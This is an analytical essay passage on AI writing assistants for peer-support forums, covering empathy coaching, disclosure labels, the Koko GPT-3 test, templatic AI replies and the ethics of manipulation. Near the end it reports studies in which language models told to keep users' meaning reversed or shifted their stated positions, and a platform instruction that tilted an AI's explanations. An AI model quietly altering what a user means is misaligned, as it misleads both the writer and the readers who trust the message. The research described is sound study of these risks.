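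The drawback of coaching is that people have to take the course. Kumar and colleagues paid their participants about $4 each. Peng and colleagues note that existing online training for supporters often takes weeks and that many people drop out. A member who comments twice a year is unlikely to sign up, but might click a button beside the comment box. Coaching could therefore replace live rewriting for regulars, but occasional commenters would still need help while writing.

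### Does the skill grow or fade?

In the coaching experiment, people had their last conversation within minutes of receiving feedback. The experiment therefore shows that they can apply advice straight away, but not that they would still do so a month later.

Practice without feedback may even make people less empathic. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Louie, Shah and colleagues had 94 novice counsellors practise on simulated patients, and randomly chose about half of them to receive AI feedback too. Those without feedback became less empathic, by about half a standard deviation. Those with feedback asked better questions and got better at reflecting back what the patient had said. Their empathy rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, so most of the empathy gap between the groups came from the decline in the group without feedback.

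Louie and colleagues suggest that the novices gradually stopped trying to be empathic because the simulated patients reacted in much the same way to empathic and unempathic messages. The patients did resist suggestions, which may have taught the novices to make fewer bad ones. Forum supporters may have a similar problem, because they often get no reply and never learn how a comment affected the recipient. Empathy also fell during the short HAILEY trial.

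Live suggestions could supply the missing feedback. One HAILEY user wrote of realising that they tended to "directly jump on to suggestions rather than being empathic first", a lesson they could use without the tool. But a supporter can also click "Replace" repeatedly without learning how to write a better reply. Louie and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions given during a task distracted learners, and some learners did worse once the help stopped.

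In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse after the researchers removed it. This does not prove that the help harmed them, because weaker puzzlers may have asked more often. How much people still reasoned for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked for help.

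This is another reason to offer supporters hints before offering them finished sentences, though the comparison is loose because a forum comment, unlike a puzzle, has no correct answer.

People may prefer writing tools that teach them less. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui and Salavath (2026) had 401 people write about gratitude with an AI that either asked reflective questions when they paused or offered text as they wrote. Participants rated the version that offered text as more usable, but those who accepted more of its suggestions felt less in control of the writing.

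Sharma and colleagues could have tested whether supporters learned from HAILEY by switching it off for a few final posts. If the HAILEY group still wrote better replies than the control group, it would have learned something. If it wrote worse ones, even the early signs of reliance would be a concern, since many supporters would use such a tool for months rather than 21 minutes.

### Does rewording change how the reader sees the writer?

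The best evidence on this comes from simulated negotiations over a bicycle repair. *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn and Klinger, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,532 people in Britain wrote one sentence to an imaginary repair shop. An assistant then advised them either to sound friendlier to make a better impression or to sound more assertive to get a better offer. Some received advice that an AI had matched to the tone of their message, while others received the same advice regardless of what they had written. Participants then chose whether to revise their sentence, and made any changes themselves.

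In a third experiment, 408 other people played the shop and rated from 1 to 9 how much they would enjoy working with the customer who wrote each message. They did not know that an assistant had been involved, and might have reacted differently if they had. The average rating was about 3.8 for the original messages and 4.6 for the friendlier revisions, in which the writers had made small changes to the wording after one line of advice.

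Readers found the assertive revisions more negative, as intended, but became less willing to make concessions. Their average willingness fell from 5.2 to 4.7 after AI-based advice and from 5.2 to 4.2 after the fixed advice. Hagedorn and Klinger had expected the reverse, because earlier research had found that anger can win concessions. Designers of a support tool could likewise choose a target emotion that has the opposite of the effect they want, even if good studies supported their choice.

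Across the first two experiments, more people revised their replies after AI-based advice (57.5%) than after fixed advice (38%), but the friendlier revisions made an equally good impression on readers either way. A support community could try fixed advice first, such as a line above the comment box reminding people to acknowledge what the seeker said.

Rewording probably also affects how a seeker sees a supporter, since the bicycle messages and support replies are both short messages from strangers. The effect is less likely to be the same size. The bicycle messages started out fairly unfriendly and had plenty of room to improve, while "Don't worry! I'm there for you" is already friendly and fails for another reason. The people playing the shop were also calm and had nothing at stake. Most importantly, they rated the customer, not their own mood, and a seeker could like a supporter but still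 be just as worried about work.

### What seekers say is still missing

As of December 2026, no published trial of an AI writing tool for peer supporters appears to have measured seekers' own distress, whether they felt supported, or whether they returned to the community. Existing studies measured what supporters wrote, how the supporters felt about it, and what onlookers thought of it. It is also unknown whether such a tool leads more members to reply, which may be its most valuable effect for someone whose post would otherwise go unanswered.

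Researchers have measured outcomes like these for peer support itself. In *A Digital Peer Support Platform to Translate Online Peer Support*, Yeo, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested a platform's effect on young adults' well-being in a randomised trial. A review, *Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People*, found studies reporting falls in depression, anxiety and self-harm, particularly where professionals were involved and moderation was strict. These findings are evidence for peer support in general, but they can't show that changing a comment's wording adds any benefit.

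A trial measuring seekers' distress would have to be bigger than HAILEY's. With 150 seekers in each group, researchers would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about a third of a standard deviation. One better-worded comment is unlikely to have that large an effect, especially since onlookers preferred HAILEY's replies by a small margin.

Researchers could more easily measure whether seekers come back, because a platform already records it, but they would still have to ask people why they left. Sharma and colleagues are right that asking carries some risk, but the risk from a short, optional question seems small in a community where any stranger can already comment.

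Researchers could also start with a small study that asks support seekers which replies they prefer. The three posts in the MepsBot study came from students with depression who had written about their own problems, and the researchers contacted them every day to check that they were all right. Supporters revised their comments in 52 of the 90 tasks. The study did not measure the students' opinions, but each student could have compared the first drafts with the final versions and said which they would rather have received.

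## What happens when recipients learn that AI helped with the words?

Koko is a free peer-support service that runs on the chat platform Discord. A member describes a problem to Koko's chatbot, which passes it to another member to answer. For a few days in October 2022, the people answering could ask the language model GPT-3 for a draft, which they could edit, send unchanged, or reject. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the test covered about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages.

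Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the results on Twitter in January 2023. Users had rated the assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved, to "well under a minute". But Morris said the approach stopped working when people learned that a machine had helped write the messages, and that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty".

This sounded as if Koko had deceived people in distress and told them afterwards. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that users did not seem to have received any warning. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that more than 1,200 people responded to the tweet, most of them critically.

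Morris replied that recipients had always known AI was involved. Koko had told users about its bot when they joined, and each assisted message carried the notice "written in collaboration with kokobot". Recipients could then decide whether to read the message. Morris told Gizmodo that the "people" who found the messages empty were the Koko team, Morris included. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) later added a note about these clarifications.

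If this account is accurate, Koko did not hide the program, but whether users consented is still disputed. Users can't learn from a short notice that the message is part of an experiment or what the risks are. Koko also promised on Discord to connect users with "real people who truly get you", so a newcomer had little reason to expect a language model. Morris told Vice (*Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling*, 2023) that everyone consents when they use the service, and that a university would have exempted such a study because Koko collected no identifying information. No ethics board reviewed the test, so nobody independent had checked his argument.

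Koko's study can't safely show whether disclosure helps or harms a supportive message, because Koko had no plan to publish it and has released no full data. The first tweet suggests that disclosure ruins such a message, while Morris's later account suggests almost the opposite, since recipients preferred messages that carried a notice. Morris did not say how large the difference in ratings was, only that p was below .001. With 30,000 ratings of each kind of message, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would be enough to produce that p-value. The faster replies are also a mixed result, because a supporter who answers in well under a minute has little time to read the post and check the draft.

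### Separating the words from the label

Researchers can isolate the effect of disclosure by varying a reply's words and its label separately. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person received a reply from either a human or an AI, with a label naming its source that was sometimes false. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

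These two effects roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt about equally heard by humans and by AI when the labels were accurate. In this experiment, honest labelling removed the AI replies' advantage but did not make them worse than ordinary human ones.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people, using only AI-generated replies to isolate the effect of labeling a reply as human or AI. In the first study, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Those who believed another participant was writing it rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who believed an AI was.

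Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies designed to show understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labeled as written by a human or by an AI. Replies that expressed shared feeling or care were rated lower when people thought an AI had written them. A phrase like "I'm there for you" would probably lose value under an AI label, because it depends on a person being there.

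In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 people and found a slightly larger effect (0.47 standard deviations).

### When a person wrote the message with help

Those experiments compared a person with a machine, but a peer supporter with a writing tool falls between the two. Rubin and colleagues found that, among people who thought a human had replied, those who suspected more AI help found the reply less empathic. This doesn't prove that suspicion lowered the ratings, because a reply that feels cold may also make people suspect that AI helped.

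Zhao looked for the same pattern and reported no significant difference in the effect of suspicion between the two groups. But among people who thought a human had written the reply, Zhao's published figures imply a fall of about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of suspicion, which is barely statistically significant. The replication therefore weakly supports the original finding.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. Compared with the human label, the human-with-AI label lowered perceived empathy as much as the AI label did.

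Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested wording close to what a support community might use. Participants imagined receiving a message from a friend called John. For some, the message ended with "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". GPT-4 had written every message, so only the label differed. On a seven-point scale, the label lowered ratings of John's warmth from 5.59 to 4.76 for a thank-you message and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology. When John bragged or blamed the participant, the label made no significant difference.

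Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence about its sender. They asked how likely a warm person would be to write as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. They then divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 meant the message was no evidence of John's warmth either way. The apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one.

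| Label compared with "human" or no label | What people rated | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" (Rubin and colleagues) | Empathy of the reply | 0.34 |
| "AI" (Zhao) | Empathy of the reply | 0.47 |
| "AI" (medical advice) | Empathy of the advice | 0.27 |
| "Human + AI" (medical advice) | Empathy of the advice | 0.26 |
| "Parts… with the help of AI" (Khadpe and colleagues) | Sender's warmth, thank-you message | about 0.9 |
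| "Parts… with the help of AI" (Khadpe and colleagues) | Sender's warmth, apology | about 1.3 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages and describe the sender rather than the message. A seeker could find a comment comforting and still think a little less of its writer. John was also fictional, and nobody reading his apology was in distress.

The amount of help may matter too. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) had 261 people in Japan rate a text's author, then rate the author again after being told that between 0% and 100% of the text was AI-written or AI-edited. The texts included a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. Ratings for trustworthiness and caring generally fell, most steeply for social and personal writing, but people who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Participants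 answered the same questions before and after seeing the supposed AI sentences highlighted, which probably made the study's purpose obvious and may have exaggerated the change.

Disclosing AI help does not always make recipients respond worse. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes a game in which players read messages from others and decided how far to trust them. In its second study, disclosure made no noticeable difference to trust. Perhaps people care less about who chose the words when they only want to know whether someone will keep a bargain.

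None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, tested the most relevant case, in which seekers read a peer supporter's own draft, lightly reworded by a program, with and without a label. In the studies by Khadpe and Nakano and their colleagues, an AI had written all the text, regardless of the label.

### Effort, experience and sincerity

A label can matter even when the words are identical because a supportive comment is also evidence that somebody read the post and cared enough to answer. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a human to read their story even though they would get no reply, so better wording could not have given them what they wanted.

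One PeerPen user imagined a suicidal poster learning that a commenter had used AI and thinking, "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment". The user thought this might feel worse than getting no answer. Kim and colleagues interviewed people about writing supportive comments, so this is a plausible guess about how people seeking support would react.

Perceived effort may not fully explain why people choose comfort from a human. In Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants repeatedly chose between accurately labelled human and AI replies. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time in the first three studies, although they rated the AI replies as more empathic and thought more effort had gone into them.

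People who saw more effort in a reply also felt more heard, and this link was stronger for human replies. It's unclear which came first, since people may credit a writer with effort because they liked the reply. The AI replies' advantage shrank from 0.83 to 0.18 points out of seven when Wenger and colleagues replaced the student assistants' replies with especially good human ones. People had chosen the source of every reply they rated, so the results may not apply to a support seeker who gets an AI-assisted comment on their post without asking for one.

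Shared experience is harder for a program to provide. A supporter who writes "I had a job like that and it nearly broke me" shows that someone has survived the same trouble. The comment helps only if it is true, and a seeker who suspects that a program wrote it has no reason to believe it. A label disclosing AI help may therefore weaken this kind of comment the most, even if the program only corrected the grammar.

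On the other hand, getting help with wording doesn't make a sincere person less sincere. People send cards with printed verses and ask friends to look over difficult letters, and few recipients feel cheated. Someone writing in a second language may need help to sound kind.

Readers partly accept this argument. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, the most common explanation, 73 of 145, was that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 attributed it to bad character. Readers still rated him as less warm, so understanding why someone used AI does not remove the penalty.

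*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to the view that only human empathy has value, argues that the worth of empathy cannot depend only on the recipient's attitude. Therapy, for example, does not become worthless because some people distrust psychologists. By the same reasoning, a seeker could be wrong to dismiss a comment that a caring supporter polished with AI. But people who distrust psychologists tend not to get much out of therapy, and a comment can't comfort someone who thinks it is fake.

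The argument from sincerity also depends on the supporter's concern coming before the words. One PeerPen user worried that easy replies would remove the step of asking, "How would I want to be treated in this situation?" Many people come to understand what the other person is going through by looking for the right words. The argument works well for a supporter who has read the post, decided what to say and borrowed a phrase, but it fails for one who pressed "Generate" and skimmed the result.

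### Many kind replies that sound alike

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, suggest that people like AI's empathy because language models have learned a popular formula. They divided replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the post, validating feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience. They then wrote each reply as a string of letters, with one letter for each tactic, and searched the strings for patterns.

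The usual AI reply paraphrases the post and validates the poster's feelings, then gives advice or information. It often adds more validation or encouragement, followed by more advice. An invented reply to the post about the stressful job might read, "It sounds like work is getting harder every day. Anyone would be exhausted. You could try talking to your boss." There is nothing wrong with this reply, but six models repeatedly wrote replies with the same structure.

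The full template matched 83% to 90% of AI replies in the first study and 40% of replies by paid writers with a background in psychology. In the second study, which used new posts and newer models, it matched 60% to 83% of AI replies but only 6% of popular Reddit comments. The Reddit users described their own experiences in 68% of their comments, while the models in the first study never did.

Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025), in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, found much the same on a larger scale. They had GPT-4-Turbo answer 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, and compared its replies with 138,758 comments by members. The AI replies scored 19% higher for empathy and 62% higher for emotional support. They were also much more alike in meaning. On average, they were 57% closer to the typical AI reply than members'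 comments were to the typical member comment. The AI replies used words such as "I" and "me" 70% less often, and took about 11 years of schooling to read, compared with 7 for the members' comments.

Both studies used models that are now old, and a model from late 2026 could avoid the template if a designer prompted it to. Those models wrote whole replies, so a tool that changes one phrase would leave more variety. But a tool that picks the wording with the best predicted effect on the recipient pushes supporters towards whatever tends to work, which is how a template forms.

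Experiments tend to miss the harm of replies that sound alike because raters judge them one at a time, while a person seeking support may read several with the same opening in one evening. Morris noticed this similarity at Koko, where the messages were well written but "sort of formulaic", and it became possible to tell which ones supporters had barely edited.

### Suspicion of people who used no AI

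Once readers know the formula of AI-assisted comments, they may start seeing it in comments that people wrote themselves. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". Their participants expected that if a tool like PeerPen became common, support seekers would doubt every comment, including those by people who had never used it. Better suggestions would not remove this doubt, because it comes from knowing that the tool exists.

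Suspecting AI because a comment matches the template would be most unfair when few people use the tool, since many of the matching comments would be human. Suppose that AI wrote 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments, and that AI and human comments match the template at the rates found in Gueorguieva and colleagues' second study. About 35 of the AI comments would match, but so would about 61 of the 950 human ones. A seeker who assumed that AI wrote every matching comment would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. If AI wrote half of the forum's comments, the seeker would be wrong about only 8% of the matching ones.

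Supporters wrongly suspected of using AI would often be the most careful ones. Empathy courses teach people to acknowledge what someone has said before offering advice, and the template begins the same way. Supporters could avoid suspicion by writing less carefully, but this would undermine the tool's purpose of improving comments.

Research is mixed on whether writers who didn't use AI are harmed when readers think they did. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people trusted human-written text less when it was labeled as AI, a result known as the "replicant effect". A 2024 study found no significant effect of such a label. Neither study tested what happens in a community where people suspect AI use but have no labels.

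### What should a community disclose?

Disclosing nothing keeps the benefit of better wording and avoids the penalty of a label. In the LinkedIn study, AI polishing without a label carried no default penalty. But this works only while nobody finds out. A supporter might mention the tool, or a seeker might recognise the formula, and the seeker would then have to reread old comments in a new light. Even seekers who never find out lose the chance to say that they would prefer a clumsy human comment. (Whether hidden help is wrong in itself is a question about manipulation.)

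Labeling each assisted comment gives seekers the most information and, if readers trust the labels, also protects supporters who used no help. The main drawback is that a label may cancel out the benefit of better wording. Labeling also penalizes people for being honest. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. To avoid the label, a supporter could paste the post into ChatGPT and copy the answer back, which would send a stranger's troubles to an outside company.

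More exact labels might reduce the penalty. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers distrusted such headlines partly because they assumed that AI had done everything. A label like "Written by a member, who used a tool to improve one sentence" might prevent that assumption. It might not help, since readers in the medical advice experiment treated "human + AI" no better than "AI". But that label did not specify what the human had done, and a more specific one would be easy to test.

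A community-wide notice, such as a line in the forum's rules, singles nobody out. Members could read it before they post, which makes it a better basis for consent than a label that arrives with the reply. However, many people skip the rules, especially in a crisis. Those who read the notice learn that any comment might be AI-assisted but not which ones are, which is the uncertainty PeerPen's users feared.

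Labelling only heavy rewriting best matches what readers say they want. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people about imagined cases of AI-assisted writing. Participants thought disclosure more necessary when the writer could not have produced the text alone or had copied much of it directly from the AI. The writer's effort did not significantly affect their answers. None of the cases involved emotional support, where effort may matter more.

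Communities could not rely on supporters to add this kind of label. Readers in Fang and colleagues' study saw more need for disclosure when the writer had let the AI take the lead, but people imagining themselves as the writer saw less need for it in that case. The supporters who relied most on the program would therefore be the least inclined to disclose that, so the tool would have to add the label.

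A rule for labeling comments written with heavy AI help would also need to define "heavy", and word count is a poor measure. If a supporter replaces "Don't worry!" with the program's suggestion, "It must be a real struggle!", and keeps "I'm there for you", the program has supplied six of the ten words, but most people would call that a light edit. A better rule might label comments in which the program supplied the main point, such as advice the supporter had not thought of. That is harder to measure, and some supporters would edit the text until the label disappeared.

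Kim and colleagues suggest recording whether a comment was AI-generated, AI-revised or lightly assisted, and letting each community decide what to show. They also propose a setting for seekers to say whether they want AI-assisted replies. There is some evidence that this choice matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found an advantage for AI support only among people who had chosen it, though the support in that study came directly from an AI.

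The most sensible arrangement seems to be a notice that members see before they first post, a setting that lets seekers ask for only unaided replies, and a label on comments that the program mostly wrote. Supporters could then accept a suggested phrase without a warning beside their name. However, the nervous supporters who most need help would be unable to use the tool on posts that ask for unaided replies, and some of those posts might get no reply.

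## When does choosing words for their effect become manipulation?

Almost everyone who comforts another person chooses words for their effect. A supporter who deletes "Don't worry!" because it might hurt is trying to influence how the seeker feels, and hardly anyone would object. Swindlers choose words for their effect too, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes their influence from the supporter's. The question is pressing for these writing tools because a seeker usually can't tell that a program helped choose the words.

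### What makes an influence manipulative?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. People know when someone is giving them reasons or threatening them, but they don't notice a manipulator's influence, which typically exploits a weakness in how they make decisions. If they noticed it, they could allow for it, and the attempt would normally fail.

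In the running example, only the supporter can see the tool, but that alone doesn't make the rewrite manipulative. "It must be a real struggle!" doesn't push the seeker towards any decision, and it works by acknowledging their trouble, not by exploiting a weakness.

Another rewrite from the earlier invented example, "You're so strong for keeping going in a job like that," is more worrying. It had the best forecast of the three candidates, but it praises the seeker for staying, and someone who was thinking of quitting might now feel that leaving would be weak. The tool would pick the sentence because it tends to earn thanks, and both the supporter and the seeker could easily miss that it also favors staying.

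On a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. Sunstein, in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The praise fails this test too, since it makes staying feel admirable without giving any reason to stay. But a hug or a gentle tone of voice also bypasses reason. Whether these are manipulative depends largely on what counts as "sufficiently", since comforting someone who is crying may not require an argument.

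Other accounts emphasise the exploitation of weakness, which can work even when it is obvious, as with a guilt trip. A forecaster trained on support threads could accurately predict that lonely people will reply warmly to "I'm always here for you", even when the promise is empty because it comes from a stranger who comments twice a year. Exploiting weakness seems to be the most serious risk for a support tool, because the tool is trained on what works on people in distress.

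In *What Is Manipulation?*, Barnhill (2014) describes manipulation as making someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they ought to be, typically against that person's interests. By this standard, frightening someone about a real danger is not manipulative, but soothing them about it may be. If a seeker's job is stressful because of a Friday deadline, calm is a reasonable target emotion, but if the boss is withholding wages, the seeker may be better off angry.

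### Is a suggested phrase only a nudge?

Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging in *Nudge* (2008), defend it with the example of a cafeteria. The food has to go in some order, and the order affects what people take, so the manager can't avoid influencing them. The manager may as well make the fruit easy to reach, provided people can still take the cake. Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", and that its designers should be willing to defend it publicly.

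This defence applies well to the supporter, because any comment box must have some design and a supporter can ignore a suggestion they dislike. The seeker doesn't have that choice, since they read only the posted comment and never see the wording it replaced. The defence can therefore justify showing the supporter a suggestion, but it doesn't settle whether the suggestion treats the seeker fairly.

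Hausman and Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, accept that something will always influence people's choices. They object when a designer deliberately uses flaws in people's thinking, because the resulting choice partly reflects the designer's tactics instead of the person's own evaluation. A mild example is a tired supporter who clicks "Replace" because it is the easiest button to press.

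Bovens (2009), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, worries that nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them. He also distinguishes between announcing that nudges are in use and making it possible to spot each one. A notice in a forum's rules can announce that nudges are in use, while a label on a comment helps readers spot a particular one.

A nudge can still work when people are told about it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) told people that a form about end-of-life care had a preselected option meant to influence them, and the option still had most of its effect. Disclosure would probably weaken a comforting message more, because the labelling experiments suggest that part of a kind message's value depends on who chose the words, whereas a preselected option works the same way whoever selected it.

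### The case for the tools

Considerate people already predict how their words will make someone feel and choose them accordingly, as these tools do. A doctor does this before giving a patient bad news, and a friend writing after a funeral may go through several drafts. Refusing to do this makes a person less careful without making them more honest. Many supporters also feel concern that they fail to express, so a suggested phrase may convey their feelings more truthfully than their own draft.

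There is some evidence that suggestions written with the reader in mind can improve conversations between strangers. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, ran experiments in which a total of 711 people discussed divisive topics in small groups and could switch groups between rounds. When the AI's suggestions took account of other members' perspectives, messages became more positive and people of different opinions mixed more. Suggestions based only on the writer's own stance left the mixing largely unchanged, and telling people to consider others' perspectives themselves had no detectable effect on it. These were short political chats, so the results don't show that such suggestions would make people in distress feel better.

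A supporter who writes "Don't worry!" without a tool's help still influences the seeker, perhaps for the worse, and leaving a post unanswered also affects the person who wrote it. If a platform knows that a common phrase often hurts people and could easily warn supporters about it, the platform also needs to justify not warning them.

Finally, the supporter can refuse a suggestion. They read it, decide whether it is true, and post it under their own name. On this view, the tool offers wording, and the supporter still decides what to say.

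### How well do these arguments hold up?

The comparison with tact holds as long as the supporter judges what to say. A tactful friend usually knows something about the reader and wouldn't invent a past illness to get a warmer reply. A program may rank a false sentence highly because it predicts the sentence will be well received, unless its designer adds a rule against this. The comparison therefore supports using suggestions that the supporter understands, believes and could have written on a better day.

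The argument about silence shows that a tool isn't wrong merely because it influences people, but it doesn't establish which influence is acceptable. A platform could use the same argument to defend wording that keeps lonely people scrolling until three in the morning.

The supporter's right to refuse a suggestion is weaker protection than it sounds. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write short political opinions, then gave them AI-written versions to edit until each reflected their view. The writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

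Other people then rated both versions from 0 to 100 without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted versions made the writers seem 4.5 points friendlier, 9.1 points more hopeful and 3.7 points less angry. The writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions they seemed to express, but accepted versions that did so. In a follow-up experiment, warnings about such changes had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

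The participants had little at stake because the researchers had assigned their topics at random. A supporter writing to someone in trouble may read a suggestion more carefully, and some HAILEY users rejected phrases that implied experiences they hadn't had. But even a supporter who checks every word can refuse a suggestion only on their own behalf, and the seeker never gets the chance to refuse it.

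### Two people influenced, one tool visible

The tool influences the supporter and, through the supporter, the seeker. The supporter knows that a program is making suggestions, while the seeker sees only a kind comment from a stranger.

Not all hidden help with writing is wrong, since friends have always helped with difficult letters without adding their names. But a friend normally wants the letter to say what the writer means, whereas a reaction forecast steers the writer toward wording that makes the reader respond in a particular way. These goals can conflict, for example when the sentence the reader would most welcome is an empty promise.

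Hidden help can also win trust that the writer hasn't earned. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence in each round of a game and let them send some of it to the writer of a paragraph, who could send money back. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The difference was 0.58 pence where the AI had changed people's impression of the writer a little, and 2.49 pence where the AI had changed that impression a lot. A seeker might likewise confide in a supporter partly because of qualities that the program added.

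A tool also differs from ordinary tact in scale. If a kind person has an odd idea of what comforts people, it affects only a few friends, who can complain. A popular tool can spread good habits, but it can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of threads. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and found that AI polishing kept their core content but reduced variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%.

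### AI edits can change what the writer is arguing

A supporter may assume that a program told to keep their meaning will do so. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested this assumption in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They asked nine language models to improve human-written posts or turn human-written arguments into posts on 13 contested topics, and explicitly told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

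A group of five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Every model shifted texts in a consistent direction on at least some topics, and the direction tended to be similar across models. Some edits reversed the writer's position. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
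|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The commercial model did much better on most of these topics, but it still reversed the stance of about one in five posts against feminism. Another model turned a sarcastic post about melting ice, which had a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into a sincere warning about the Arctic.

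These rates are approximate because no human checked the positions. The classifiers were about 87% accurate on the original posts and 90% on the arguments. They may also have misclassified a more cheerful tone as support, which would exaggerate some of the shifts. But random errors would produce reversals in both directions, and most of them went one way.

Small shifts can grow as people read each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this with a standard formula for how opinions spread:

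new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts the person reads

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. An edited post moves its readers slightly, they write new posts that reflect the change, and the tool then shifts those posts too. In the simplest version, everyone uses the tool and friends influence each other equally. The tool keeps a share m of each opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. The long-run change in average opinion is then the average shift from a single round of editing multiplied by:

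(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, this comes to about 1.9. In simulations on a real Twitter network where 60% of users had the tool edit all their posts, the long-run change in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the single-round shift. No one has measured this in a live community, and real people also get their opinions from elsewhere.

The study didn't test support messages, but support messages take positions too. A supporter might draft, "Your boss is taking advantage of you. I'd start looking for another job." A tool designed to keep recipients calm could suggest, "It sounds like your boss expects a lot. Maybe there's a way to make things more manageable." This is gentler, but it no longer blames the boss or advises the seeker to leave. If the tool made similar changes in thousands of threads, members could gradually come to advise each other to put up with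 bad situations, even though none of them had decided that this was good advice.

Telling an AI program to preserve the writer's position may not stop it from making that position sound more extreme. Röttger and colleagues tried a 113-word instruction, which didn't significantly reduce the effect. They cut it by about 55% by generating several versions and picking the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's stance least. But writers then preferred the AI's text to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A support tool could similarly check whether each rewrite changes the supporter's advice and warn them if it does, although supporters might like the tool less as a result.

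### When calm suits the platform

Someone other than the supporter and the seeker usually decides what the tool aims for, and small decisions about that aim can have large effects. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the AI model Grok explains posts, and applied it to 78 posts about abortion, half on each side. The explanations supported the position of anti-abortion posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. Most of this gap came from one instruction to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. X had published the instruction, but a user reading an explanation wouldn't see it.

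A platform might have its own reasons to want calm. Suppose a member seeking support writes that another member keeps messaging them and that the moderators have ignored two reports. A supporter drafts, "That's not okay. Report it again, and post about it if they still do nothing." The tool suggests, "That sounds really upsetting. Be gentle with yourself tonight." The suggestion may well get a calmer reply, but it also spares the platform a third report and a public complaint.

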